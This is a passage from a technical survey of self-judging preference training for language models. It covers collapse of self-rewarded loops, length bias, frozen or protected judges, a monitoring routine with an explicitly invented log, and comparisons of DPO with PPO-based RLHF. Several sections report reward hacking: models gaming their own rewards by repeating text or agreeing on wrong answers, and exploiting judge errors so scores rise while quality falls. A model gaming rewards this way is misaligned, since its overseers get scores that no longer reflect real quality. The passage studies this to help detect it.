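The squaring in the Sydney example also removes variety, because every answer except the favourite becomes rarer. Reinforcement learning experiments show that this can lead to collapse. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested three rewards a model can compute for itself on mathematics problems: how certain it is of its tokens, how low the entropy of its predictions is, and whether an answer matches the majority of its own answers. All three improved accuracy at first and later collapsed,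 on both training sets.

The reward kept rising as accuracy fell. A model can lower its entropy by repeating the same text, and it can reach perfect agreement among its answers by giving the same wrong one every time. In one printed example, a model trained on majority votes worked out correctly that 109 + 33 = 142, then gave the final value as 0.

*When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) reports that every label-free method it tested eventually collapsed on validation problems. Llama3.1-8B, the weakest reasoner tested, declined from the start under all of them. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) found that collapse was worse with larger training sets and with base models whose predictions had higher entropy. These experiments used reinforcement learning instead of DPO, so they are only indirect evidence about DPO loops, but their rewards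 have the same weakness.

Repeated DPO does not always reduce variety. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model over repeated cycles to see whether small traits in its writing would grow. When each cycle continued from the previous cycle's model, the traits often became stronger, sometimes to an extreme. The responses generally became less predictable, though variety dropped in the runs where the text lost coherence.

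### Length and losses elsewhere

Answers usually get longer over the rounds, as in the reruns on Mistral 7B Instruct, but a judge that prefers shorter text can make them too short. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) used a model judge to label pairs for DPO and asked for texts of about 300 characters. The judge preferred the shorter text in 68% of the pairs it examined. After training on 240 pairs, the model's median output was 75 characters. Balancing the lengths over the whole dataset did not help, because DPO still learned from the length difference within each pair.

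A limit on length that the team had set in advance caught the failure before any human evaluation. The team then added a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{w}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

With $w = 0.1$, the median length recovered to 156 characters, and the model won 77% of blind comparisons. With $w = 0.3$, the texts were slightly longer but lost the style the training was meant to produce.

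Correcting one bias can also create another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty while training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a separate reward model. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. The team ran each setting with four random seeds. Self-judging loops that rely on a length penalty, such as DICE, could have the same problem.

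Gains on the target task can likewise hide losses on others. In the Co-rewarding experiments, one version of the method raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, from 39.2% to 49.8%. But the model's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 57.3% to 49.9%. Training with the correct answers as the reward lowered the IFEval score further, to 47.5%, so the likely cause is narrow training on mathematics rather than self-judging. With Qwen3-8B, the same method raised the IFEval score by almost 10 points.

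### Freezing or slowing the judge

The simplest remedy is to keep a copy of the starting model as the judge. The developer has to store a second set of weights, but judging and training happen at different times, so the two copies don't have to be in GPU memory together. The larger drawback is that the judge can no longer improve. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B after three rounds on safety questions with unaltered prompts. The next part describes the remedy called protected directions.

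| | Answer quality (%) | Fidelity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 89.9 | 84.8 |
| Current model judges | 92.2 | 91.1 |
| Frozen judge | 91.5 | 84.8 |
| Protected directions | 91.9 | 89.9 |

Freezing the judge lowered answer quality by 0.7 points in a run that was going well, but prevented a loss of nearly 13 points in the label-flipping experiment at 72.1% fidelity. It is therefore worthwhile for a developer who can't tell in advance which kind of run to expect. The frozen judge's fidelity stayed at 84.8%, but this isn't guaranteed, because the model may start to write answers that the old judge evaluates incorrectly.

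A slowly changing judge is a compromise between a fixed judge and one that changes as fast as the model in training. In the second version of Co-rewarding, a teacher model writes eight answers to each problem, and the majority answer becomes the label. After every training step, the teacher's weights move towards those of the model in training, by 1% of the difference at first and by 0.01% at the end. The teacher takes about 70 steps to close half of a fixed gap at 1%, and about 7,000 at 0.01%.

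This version remained stable on both training sets. On four mathematics tests, the slowly updated teacher beat a fixed one by an average of 1.3 to 2.8 points, depending on the model and training set. The teacher needs no additional network, because GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Zhang and colleagues used, already keeps a reference model in memory, but it does have to write eight more answers per problem. Another version, which compares a model's answers to a question with its answers to the same question rephrased, remained stable on one training set but collapsed on the other.

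A judge that changes quickly is not always harmful. *J-Zero* (2026) trains its judge along with the answering model, and the judge's accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 92.6% to 94.0% over the rounds. This suggests that deliberate training can keep a judge accurate. But RM-Bench is a fixed test, so the result does not measure how accurate the judge is on the model's latest answers.

### Protecting the judge during training

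Zhu and colleagues propose a way to keep one set of weights while limiting how much training on answers can disturb the judge. It works as follows:

1. Before training, collect 16 questions with answers from the starting model. These are the probes.
2. At the start of each round, compute the judge's score for each probe, which is the log-probability of "safe" minus that of "unsafe".
3. Compute the gradient of each score. Together, the gradients show which changes to the weights would affect the verdicts most directly.
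4. At every training step, split the planned update into a part that lies along these directions and a part that does not. Halve the first part and leave the second unchanged.

If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the gradients, the planned update $\Delta$ becomes $\Delta - \alpha QQ^\top\Delta$, with $\alpha = 0.5$. To a first approximation, this halves the step's effect on the 16 verdicts.

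With unaltered prompts, the method raised Llama-3.2-3B's final answer quality from 45.4% to 84.4%. The model started at 88.6%, so the method prevented most of the damage but did not make the loop useful. The three models that were already improving scored 0.2 to 0.3 points lower with the method.

The method requires no outside labels, but this is also its main weakness, because the gradients show which directions affect the verdicts but not whether a change would make them better or worse. Zhu and colleagues used trusted labels to examine the removed part of the updates in a healthy run and found that 45% of it would have improved the judge and 40% would have harmed it. Full protection, with $\alpha = 1$, therefore lowered answer quality by 1.7 points compared with the ordinary loop.

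With 16 probes, a round took 2.4% longer. Peak GPU memory rose from 66.1 to 70.3 GB and peak CPU memory from 2.1 to 15.1 GB. The probes should come from the task the model is training on, because safety probes gave much less protection when the model trained on knowledge and science questions.

### Fresh labels, restarts and early stopping

New labels from a trusted source are the only remedy that adds information the model lacks. The best evidence for them is the label-correction half of the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, although GPT-5 made the corrections, not people. Correcting 30% of the wrong labels was enough to make Llama-3.2-3B improve briefly instead of declining immediately. A developer does not know which labels are wrong, so they would have to relabel about 30% of all the answers at random to correct the same share. That may be affordable for a small loop but removes much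 of the reason for self-judging in a large one.

Restarting from the original model in each round takes very little extra effort. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, traits mostly stopped growing when every round began from the original model, even though the training data still came from earlier rounds. The experiment tracked stylistic traits, not errors in judging, so its relevance to self-judged preference data is plausible but untested.

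Early stopping keeps the best model from before the loop fails, without preventing the failure. It suits runs in which performance rises and then falls, but it could not have helped Llama3.1-8B on mathematics, because that model never improved. The step at which a model collapses may also be useful, because *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) finds that it predicts how much the model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning. The same paper reports that small training sets prevent collapse.

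Early stopping requires a measure of quality that doesn't come from the model being trained. Yuan and colleagues used Claude 2's judgments. The final evaluation then needs different questions from those used to decide when to stop, as it also does when questions are used to choose a judging template.

### A monitoring routine

Before the first round, the developer should set aside prompts to keep out of training, choose a trusted outside judge, and record all the measures below for the starting model. After each round, the new model answers the held-out prompts, and the developer compares its results with those of the starting model and the previous round's model. No study has established limits that work for every model, so the limits in this table are starting points to adjust.

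| What to log | How to measure it | Stop the run if |
|---|---|---|
| Outside quality | Trusted judge's scores or length-controlled win rate | It falls clearly below the best earlier round |
| Self-reward fidelity | Agreement with the trusted judge on the model's new answers | It falls by more than sampling error explains |
| Label accuracy | Share of pairs in which the trusted judge prefers the chosen answer | It approaches 50% |
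| The model's own score | Average over all new answers | It rises for two rounds while outside quality does not |
| Length | Median and longest tenth of answers | The median leaves a range set in advance |
| Variety | Number of different answers among several samples per prompt | Most samples become nearly identical on open-ended prompts |
| Other abilities | Fixed tests of factual accuracy, mathematics and instruction-following | Any score falls by more than the developer agreed to accept |

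The rule about the model's own score is adapted from Wahi's *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), where a warning is triggered when the training score improves but the held-out score does not. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring expressed confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), as well as length, in the trained model's own answers.

Fidelity is the most expensive measure to track because it needs new trusted labels in every round. Zhu and colleagues estimated it from small samples for a model whose fidelity on the full set was 91.1%. The estimates had a standard deviation of 3.0 points with 32 labels and 1.1 points with 256. Simple random sampling would give about 5.0 and 1.8 points, which are safer figures for planning.

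As few as 32 labels are usually enough to detect a collapse of 20 points or more. The smaller drops that matter most are harder to detect. In the safety experiment, a fall from 84.8% to 80.6% separated a healthy run from one that barely improved, and detecting a difference that size between two rounds takes about 600 labels per round. A developer with a smaller budget can label the same number of answers in every round and look for a steady decline.

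The following log is invented. It comes from a loop on short factual questions, with eight sampled answers per prompt.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own average score | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Outside quality (%) | 71 | 75 | 75 | 68 |
| Fidelity (%) | 85 | 86 | 78 | 69 |
| Chosen answer confirmed (%) | 73 | 74 | 64 | 55 |
| Median length (words) | 60 | 64 | 71 | 110 |
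| Different answers among eight | 3.9 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

The developer should stop after round 2 and keep the model from round 1. Outside quality has not yet fallen, but fidelity has dropped by eight points, and the outside judge now rejects more than a third of the labels that would train the next model. Before trying another round from the round 1 model, the developer could use a frozen copy of that model as the judge or pay for trusted labels on some of the new pairs.

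## Comparing the result with RLHF

Even if a self-judging loop never collapses, it can produce a worse model than RLHF would have from the same labels. The difference could come from the optimiser, the answers used for training, or the source of the judgements.

RLHF normally combines reinforcement learning, on-policy answers and a separate reward model, but a developer can choose each of these separately. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the reward model and the on-policy answers but replaced reinforcement learning with DPO. In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) kept reinforcement learning but had the model judge its own answers instead of using a separate reward model.

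| Method | Optimiser | Answers | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | DPO | Fixed dataset | People or a stronger model |
| Sr-DPO | DPO | Fixed dataset | Outside labels, weighted by the model |
| Self-rewarding loop | DPO | New every round | The model |
| Online DPO | DPO | New every step | Reward model |
| RLHF | Reinforcement learning | New every step | Reward model |
| SERL | Reinforcement learning | New every step | The model |

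An experiment isolates one cause only if its two methods differ in a single column. The self-rewarding loop and RLHF differ in all three.

### Memory, sampling and labels

RLHF with PPO keeps four networks in memory, according to Wang and colleagues, while DPO keeps two. Mixed-precision training commonly needs about 16 bytes of memory per trained parameter and 2 bytes per frozen one. If every network has 8 billion parameters, PPO needs roughly 288 GB: 128 GB each for the language model and the value model, and 16 GB each for the reference model and the reward model. DPO needs roughly 144 GB because it drops the value model, which saves 128 GB, and the reward model, which saves 16 GB.

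Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a more recent reinforcement learning algorithm, has no value model either. It samples several answers to a prompt and measures each reward against the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

If four answers have rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, their advantages are +1, 0, 0 and −1, so training makes the first answer more likely and the last less likely. Many versions also divide by the group's standard deviation. With a reward model, GRPO needs about 160 GB in the example, so DPO saves little memory by comparison.

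| Method | Models in memory | New answers per prompt | Judging per prompt | Labels from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | 4 | One or more at every step | One reward-model pass per answer | Pairs for the reward model |
| RLHF with GRPO | 3 | Several at every step | One reward-model pass per answer | Pairs for the reward model |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 2 | None | None | One per pair |
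| Sr-DPO | 2 | None | Four extra forward passes per pair | One per pair |
| Self-rewarding loop | 2 | 4 per round | 12 written judgements | 3,200 answers and 1,630 judging examples |
| DICE | 2 | 16 per round | 32 forward passes | Pairs for the first DPO model |
| SERL | 1 | 4 at every step | 24 written judgements | None after the starting model |

SERL needs only one model because it drops the KL penalty and, with it, the reference model. But its judging takes a lot of compute. If each written judgement has 200 tokens, the 24 judgements for each prompt total 4,800 tokens, more than the roughly 3,000 tokens in the four answers. A reward model would score the same answers in four forward passes.

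*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, estimates that PPO training takes four to eight times as much compute as direct methods. Much of this difference comes from generating new answers during training. A self-judging loop also has to generate new answers, so it loses part of DPO's saving.

### Which advantages researchers have measured

Self-judging needs no reward model by design, so the only thing to test is how much this saves. How useful that is depends on whether a reward model is already available. Lanchantin and colleagues, for example, did not have to train one because they used Athene-RM-8B, which is public.

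The evidence that self-judged preference data reduces the need for human labelling comes from comparisons with DPO. SPA started from 3.3% of UltraFeedback's labels and beat DPO trained on all of them, but Kim and colleagues did not compare it with RLHF on the same 2,000 labels. A reward model trained on those labels could also have scored any number of new answers.

Some direct evidence supports the claim that DPO training is more stable. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 38.6% of introductory programming problems within five attempts before PPO training, but only 18.0% after a basic PPO run with a batch size of 64. Normalising the advantages raised the share to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and a slowly updated reference model to 44.4%. PPO therefore needs careful tuning, and a comparison with an untuned run would make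 DPO look better than it is.

But in the same study, training with DPO on a harder set of programming problems left the model writing meaningless code that solved none of them. Having the model judge its own preference data adds the risk of collapse.

No one has tested the claim that the judge improves with the model against a tuned RLHF run. Yuan and colleagues measured a small improvement in judging, and Kim and colleagues found that an updated implicit reward judged better than PairRM, a fixed reward model. RLHF developers can also retrain the reward model on new answers, so a test of the claim would need to compare against RLHF with a retrained reward model.

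### The comparisons of 2024

Two large studies compared DPO with well-tuned PPO in 2024, and PPO performed better in both. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* compared them on dialogue and safety using Llama 2 7B, and on code using Code Llama 34B. In iterative DPO, the model writes new answers in each round, and a reward model or a set of program tests labels them.

| Task and measure | Fine-tuned model | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
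|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, score from an unrelated reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF, safe answers (%) | 52.1 | 95.8 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| SafeRLHF, helpfulness score | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems solved (%) | 38.6 | – | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| CodeContests, problems solved (%) | 15.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 22.4 |

On HH-RLHF, iterative DPO closed about three fifths of the gap between DPO and PPO. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers to DPO's by 42 to 30 (28 ties), and to iterative DPO's by 36 to 28 (36 ties).

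The difference in helpfulness on SafeRLHF is partly due to the training data. The DPO model in the table was trained without the pairs in which both answers were safe, which were the pairs labelled for helpfulness. With those pairs included, DPO scored +2.46 for helpfulness, but only 80.8% of its answers were safe. PPO from a comparable starting model still did better on both measures, scoring +4.47 for helpfulness with 99.6% of its answers safe.

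Bad labels are a weaker explanation for the results on code, because tests label programs almost perfectly. How the team built the pairs may have contributed to these results. When the model wrote no correct program for an APPS problem, the team used a solution from the dataset as the chosen answer, so those pairs were not fully on-policy.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller difference. They trained TÜLU 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2, with both methods on five datasets. They trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs they used for DPO. The scores are averages over tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction-following.

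| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO led DPO by 0.7 points on average, a statistically significant difference. It was 2.9 points better at coding and 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points in safety came entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO scored 67.3. On the other four datasets, their safety scores were within a point of each other.

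The choice of data mattered far more. Across 14 datasets, the average score of DPO models ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites this study as evidence that DPO can match PPO when the preference data are good. The table gives little support for this, because PPO's lead is as large on UltraFeedback, the best dataset, as on any other.

Ivison and colleagues also found that a more accurate judge does not always produce a better model. Training a 13-billion-parameter reward model on more varied data raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the score of the language model trained with it fell from 62.2 to 61.6. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the language model scored 62.8, mostly because it improved at school mathematics. Developers of self-judging methods should therefore be careful not to assume that more accurate judging will produce a better model.

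*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, examined why on-policy methods did better. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the fixed data explained the difference on its own. Offline training made models better at telling good answers from bad but worse at writing good ones, and on-policy training did the opposite. This suggests a trade-off between judging well and writing well for a model that has to do both.

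### On-policy answers and the optimiser

Lanchantin and colleagues separated these two causes. They started every run from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used the same reward model to judge all answers to general user prompts. Offline DPO used answers from the starting model throughout. In the other DPO runs, the model that wrote the answers was updated every ten steps, every five steps or at every step. DPO trained on the best and worst answers to each prompt, while GRPO trained on the reward model's scores.

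The table includes results from separate runs on mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled, GPT-4 judge (%) | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge (%) | MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| DPO, updated every 10 steps | 81.6 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| DPO, updated every step | 83.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
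| GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

Moving from offline to online DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 30 points and the Arena-Hard score by 12. Changing the optimiser had a smaller, inconsistent effect. Online DPO scored 8 points higher than GRPO on AlpacaEval, 4 points lower on Arena-Hard, and about the same in mathematics. For this model, on-policy answers explain most of reinforcement learning's advantage over offline DPO.

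Most self-judging loops update the model that writes the answers only once per round, and Yuan and colleagues updated it twice in total. Updating every ten steps was enough for most of the gain on AlpacaEval, so a self-judging loop might improve with more frequent updates, even without a better judge. The frozen-judge experiments suggest keeping the judge fixed while testing more frequent updates.

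Other recent studies have not produced a consistent ranking. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) trained TÜLU 3 8B models to follow precise instructions that a program can check, such as limits on length or format. GRPO consistently beat DPO with the same prompts, starting model and checks. However, DPO trained on sampled pairs, while GRPO generates new answers during training, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the optimiser from the effect of the answers used.

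*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared methods under identical conditions and found that their ranking changed with model size. At 1.5 billion parameters, a variant of GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points. None of the 20 modified DPO losses tested was significantly better than plain DPO. This is a reason for caution about Sr-DPO, which also modifies the loss and whose gains were measured against a baseline with an untuned $\beta$.

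*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compared DPO, GRPO and PPO on three small models. On each model, the three methods' average scores over eight kinds of task were within 0.25 points of each other. On SmolLM-3B, only PPO scored higher than the starting model. Such a test cannot show much about which method is better if training barely changes a model.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compared DPO with training directly on a reward, using HH-RLHF data and two model families. Starting from a fine-tuned Qwen model, DPO won 82.0% of decided comparisons with the original model, and direct-reward training won 73.8%. Starting from a fine-tuned Gemma model, DPO won 54.2% and direct-reward training won 75.9%. The better method differed between the two families, so a conclusion drawn from testing only one would not have held for the other.

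### Reinforcement learning on the model's own judgements

SERL shows what happens when only the source of the judgements differs from RLHF. For each prompt, training works as follows:

1. The model writes four answers, which form six pairs.
2. It compares each pair four times in writing, twice in each order, to reduce position bias.
3. Each answer's reward is its share of wins. Only comparisons between answers of similar length count, and a win by the shorter answer counts for more.
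4. Each judgement also gets a reward: +1 if it agrees with the overall ranking of the answers and −1 if it contradicts it.
5. A version of GRPO updates the model on both the answers and the judgements.

The length rule requires the two answers to be within about 20% of each other in length, and it multiplies each win by the loser's length divided by the winner's. A 900-character answer that beats a 1,000-character one therefore counts as 1.11 wins.

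Ou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with SERL and with several other self-judging methods. All figures are AlpacaEval 2 win rates.

| Method | Length-controlled (%) | Uncorrected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.4 | 55.1 |
| Self-rewarding loop | 51.3 | 53.7 |
| Meta-Rewarding | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Online DPO, judged by the model | 54.1 | 59.7 |
| SERL without the reward for judgements | 54.5 | 65.5 |
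| SERL | 59.9 | 69.9 |

SERL beat self-judged online DPO by almost six points. At least on length-controlled win rate, most of this gain seems to have come from training the judge rather than from the optimiser. Without the reward for judgements, SERL's win rate was 54.5%, about the same as online DPO's. Without the position swap, the judge began to favour the second answer and the win rate fell to 54.0%.

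The reward for judgements measures consistency, not accuracy, so a consistently biased judge receives the full reward. Longer training could therefore strengthen the bias, but Ou and colleagues trained for only a few dozen steps.

SERL's lead was smaller on other tasks. GPT-4o preferred SERL's summaries to those of self-judged online DPO 55.2% of the time and its stories 50.5% of the time, the latter being practically a tie. Ou and colleagues ran the self-rewarding loop and Meta-Rewarding without their usual fine-tuning on outside examples so that no method had outside help. This makes the comparison consistent but probably weakens both baselines.

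Ou and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can work with a model's own judgements. They did not train Qwen3-8B with a reward model learned from human preferences, so their results do not show how much better or worse this approach is than RLHF.

Results from methods that don't use self-judging also suggest that the form of the judgements can matter more than the optimiser. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin et al., 2026) reports length-controlled win rates for several methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct. DPO reached 40.3%, and GRPO with an ordinary reward model reached 41.9%. The paper's own method reached 56.5% with a preference model that scores answers on three separate dimensions. The method puts these scores on the same scale before adding them up. All the methods start from the same model but may not use the same labels, so the close results for DPO and GRPO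 are only rough evidence that the two perform equally well.

### When the two objectives differ in theory

The derivation of DPO shows that it matches RLHF at the optimum if the models are flexible enough. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) examine the case where the models are too limited to reach that optimum. They assume unlimited data and perfect training, so any remaining difference comes from what the networks can represent.

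| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Language model can represent the best policy** | RLHF and DPO are equal | DPO is at least as good |
| **Language model cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

If the reward model is too limited, RLHF loses information when it compresses the preferences into a score, whereas DPO learns from the preferences directly. If the language model is too limited, RLHF finds the policy with the highest expected reward after the KL penalty, among those the model can represent. DPO finds the one that best predicts the labels, which can score lower on that measure. Training DPO on on-policy answers cannot always remove this disadvantage. When both networks are limited in the same way, RLHF and DPO reach the same quality, and online DPO can do better than either.

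Limited data create another difference between DPO and RLHF. Shi and colleagues construct an example in which the true reward depends on only $k$ of an answer's $d$ possible features. With $n$ samples, DPO's error is at least of the order of $d/n$, while a suitable reward-learning method achieves about $k\log d/n$. With 10,000 features, of which 10 matter, the second figure is roughly 100 times smaller, ignoring constants. This factor does not carry over to language models, because the example is a simple linear task and the advantage depends on a reward learner that looks for a few important features.

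*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) argues that DPO can be misspecified, meaning that the set of rewards it can express may not contain the true one. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* shows that DPO's equivalence to RLHF depends on an implicit assumption. Its corrected loss beat DPO by 3.7 points on Arena-Hard but by only 0.55 points in raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

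All of this theory assumes that the labels come from the true reward, with some noise. Nothing guarantees this when the model judges its own data, so even a perfect optimiser would only find the model that the judge rates highest.

### Over-optimising the judge

A reward model is an imperfect substitute for human preferences. As training raises the reward model's scores, answer quality usually improves at first, but the language model may then learn to exploit the reward model's errors, so that scores keep rising while quality levels off or falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

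In an extreme case, Ou and colleagues used GRPO to train a model with a very simple reward, the word overlap between its summaries and reference summaries. Its summaries averaged 248 characters, against 1,190 for SERL's, and GPT-4o preferred SERL's in 99% of comparisons. Poor reference summaries may partly explain these results.

The damage can be less obvious with learned reward models. Ivison and colleagues found that longer PPO training kept improving AlpacaEval results while scores for mathematics and precise instruction-following fell. Very high win rates are suspect for the same reason. Online DPO gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model a length-controlled win rate of 83.1%. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 80.9% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model after reinforcement learning on a reward model. Ou and colleagues report 57.5% for GPT-4o. The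 small models are unlikely to be better assistants than GPT-4o in general, so they have probably learned to produce answers that this kind of judge rates highly.

DPO can still exploit errors in the preferences it learned, even though it has no separate reward model. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* proves that every solution PPO can reach, including one that exploits the reward model, also minimises the DPO loss. Some solutions that minimise the DPO loss cannot be reached by PPO, so DPO can fail in additional ways.

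Suppose that a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives A and B a probability of one half each and never writes C. The only preference pair ranks A above B. If the trained model gives A the probability $a$ and B the probability $b$, the DPO loss is

$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

This is lowest when $b = 0$, whatever the value of $a$. A model that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time therefore fits the data perfectly, although nobody has judged C. PPO cannot reach this solution, because its KL penalty covers every answer the model writes, and writing C at all would make the penalty infinite.

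The proof shows that DPO permits such a model, not that training will produce one. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight answers, the team found a milder form of the problem, in which DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the preference data from 0.11 to 0.23.

On-policy training can correct this, because answer C then appears among the new samples and a judge can reject it. In a self-judging loop, this works only if the model itself judges C to be bad.

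### Judging a comparison

The test judge should be unrelated to the source of the training labels. GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's labels, and a GPT-4 model is also the usual judge in AlpacaEval 2, so a model trained on UltraFeedback can raise its win rate by learning preferences particular to GPT-4. This would distort a comparison between RLHF trained on human labels and a method such as SPA. A second judge helps only if it is sufficiently different from the first. Ou and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo gave similar judgments, but both models come from OpenAI and may share biases.

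Length control matters even when the average length hardly changes. SERL's answers were slightly shorter than the starting model's, yet correcting for length reduced its gain from 14.8 points to 7.5. Human raters provide the most direct check, because RLHF is meant to learn human preferences. They can also reverse a model judge's verdict, as they did for the summaries in the original DPO experiments.

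A comparison also needs enough prompts. The standard error of a win rate $p$ on $n$ prompts is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a win rate of 50%, the standard error is 1.8 points on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and 5.6 points on a benchmark with 80 prompts. The true win rate could plausibly differ from the measured one by up to 3.5 points on AlpacaEval and 11 points on the smaller benchmark. Distinguishing a 52% win rate from 50% takes about 2,500 prompts.

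When two models are each compared with the same baseline, both win rates contain this error. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the difference between the win rates would be about 2.5 points on 805 prompts. SERL's gain over its starting model is well above this, but the 1.6-point difference between DPO and GRPO in Umer and colleagues' results and the 0.55-point difference in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* are smaller.

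Ties reduce the information further. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, 507 of 800 comparisons between a DPO-trained Gemma model and the original were ties. The other 293 gave a win rate of 47.1%, with a plausible range of 41.5% to 52.8%.

These calculations account only for the choice of prompts. A second training run with another random seed may produce a noticeably different model, as SPA's results with different seed pairs showed. Testing many methods also makes it more likely that one will appear better by luck. If 20 useless variants each have a 5% chance of appearing better than DPO, at least one will do so 64% of the time. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* therefore used 100 training runs for its DPO variants and a stricter threshold for each comparison.

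A direct test of self-judging against RLHF would start both runs from the same model and the same human labels. One run would use a reward model trained on those labels, and the other would train the model itself on them and then use its judgements. Both would use the same prompts, optimiser and schedule for generating new answers, and would be tuned with equal effort. Repeating both runs with a second optimiser would show whether the result depends on the optimiser.

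### What developers use

Wang and colleagues write that GPT-4, Claude and Gemini relied on RLHF. Ivison and colleagues list TÜLU 2, Zephyr and Mixtral-Instruct among the open models trained with DPO. DPO appealed to open-model developers because it was easy to implement.

For reasoning models, researchers have since turned to reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. DeepSeek-R1 made this approach prominent in 2025, using GRPO on tasks such as mathematics and code. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, a survey from August 2026, reports that earlier models mainly used PPO or DPO to improve instruction-following, safety and general quality, while newer ones increasingly train on long reasoning, search, tool use and checkable results.

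The methods can also be used in sequence on the same model. TÜLU 3 8B is available both after supervised fine-tuning and after a further DPO stage, and *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* applied GRPO to each version. A model described as trained by reinforcement learning may therefore also have had a DPO stage.

The published tests of self-judged DPO used open models of up to about 70 billion parameters. They do not show whether the newest commercial models use this method, and the general shift towards reinforcement learning does not reveal who judges answers that no program can check.
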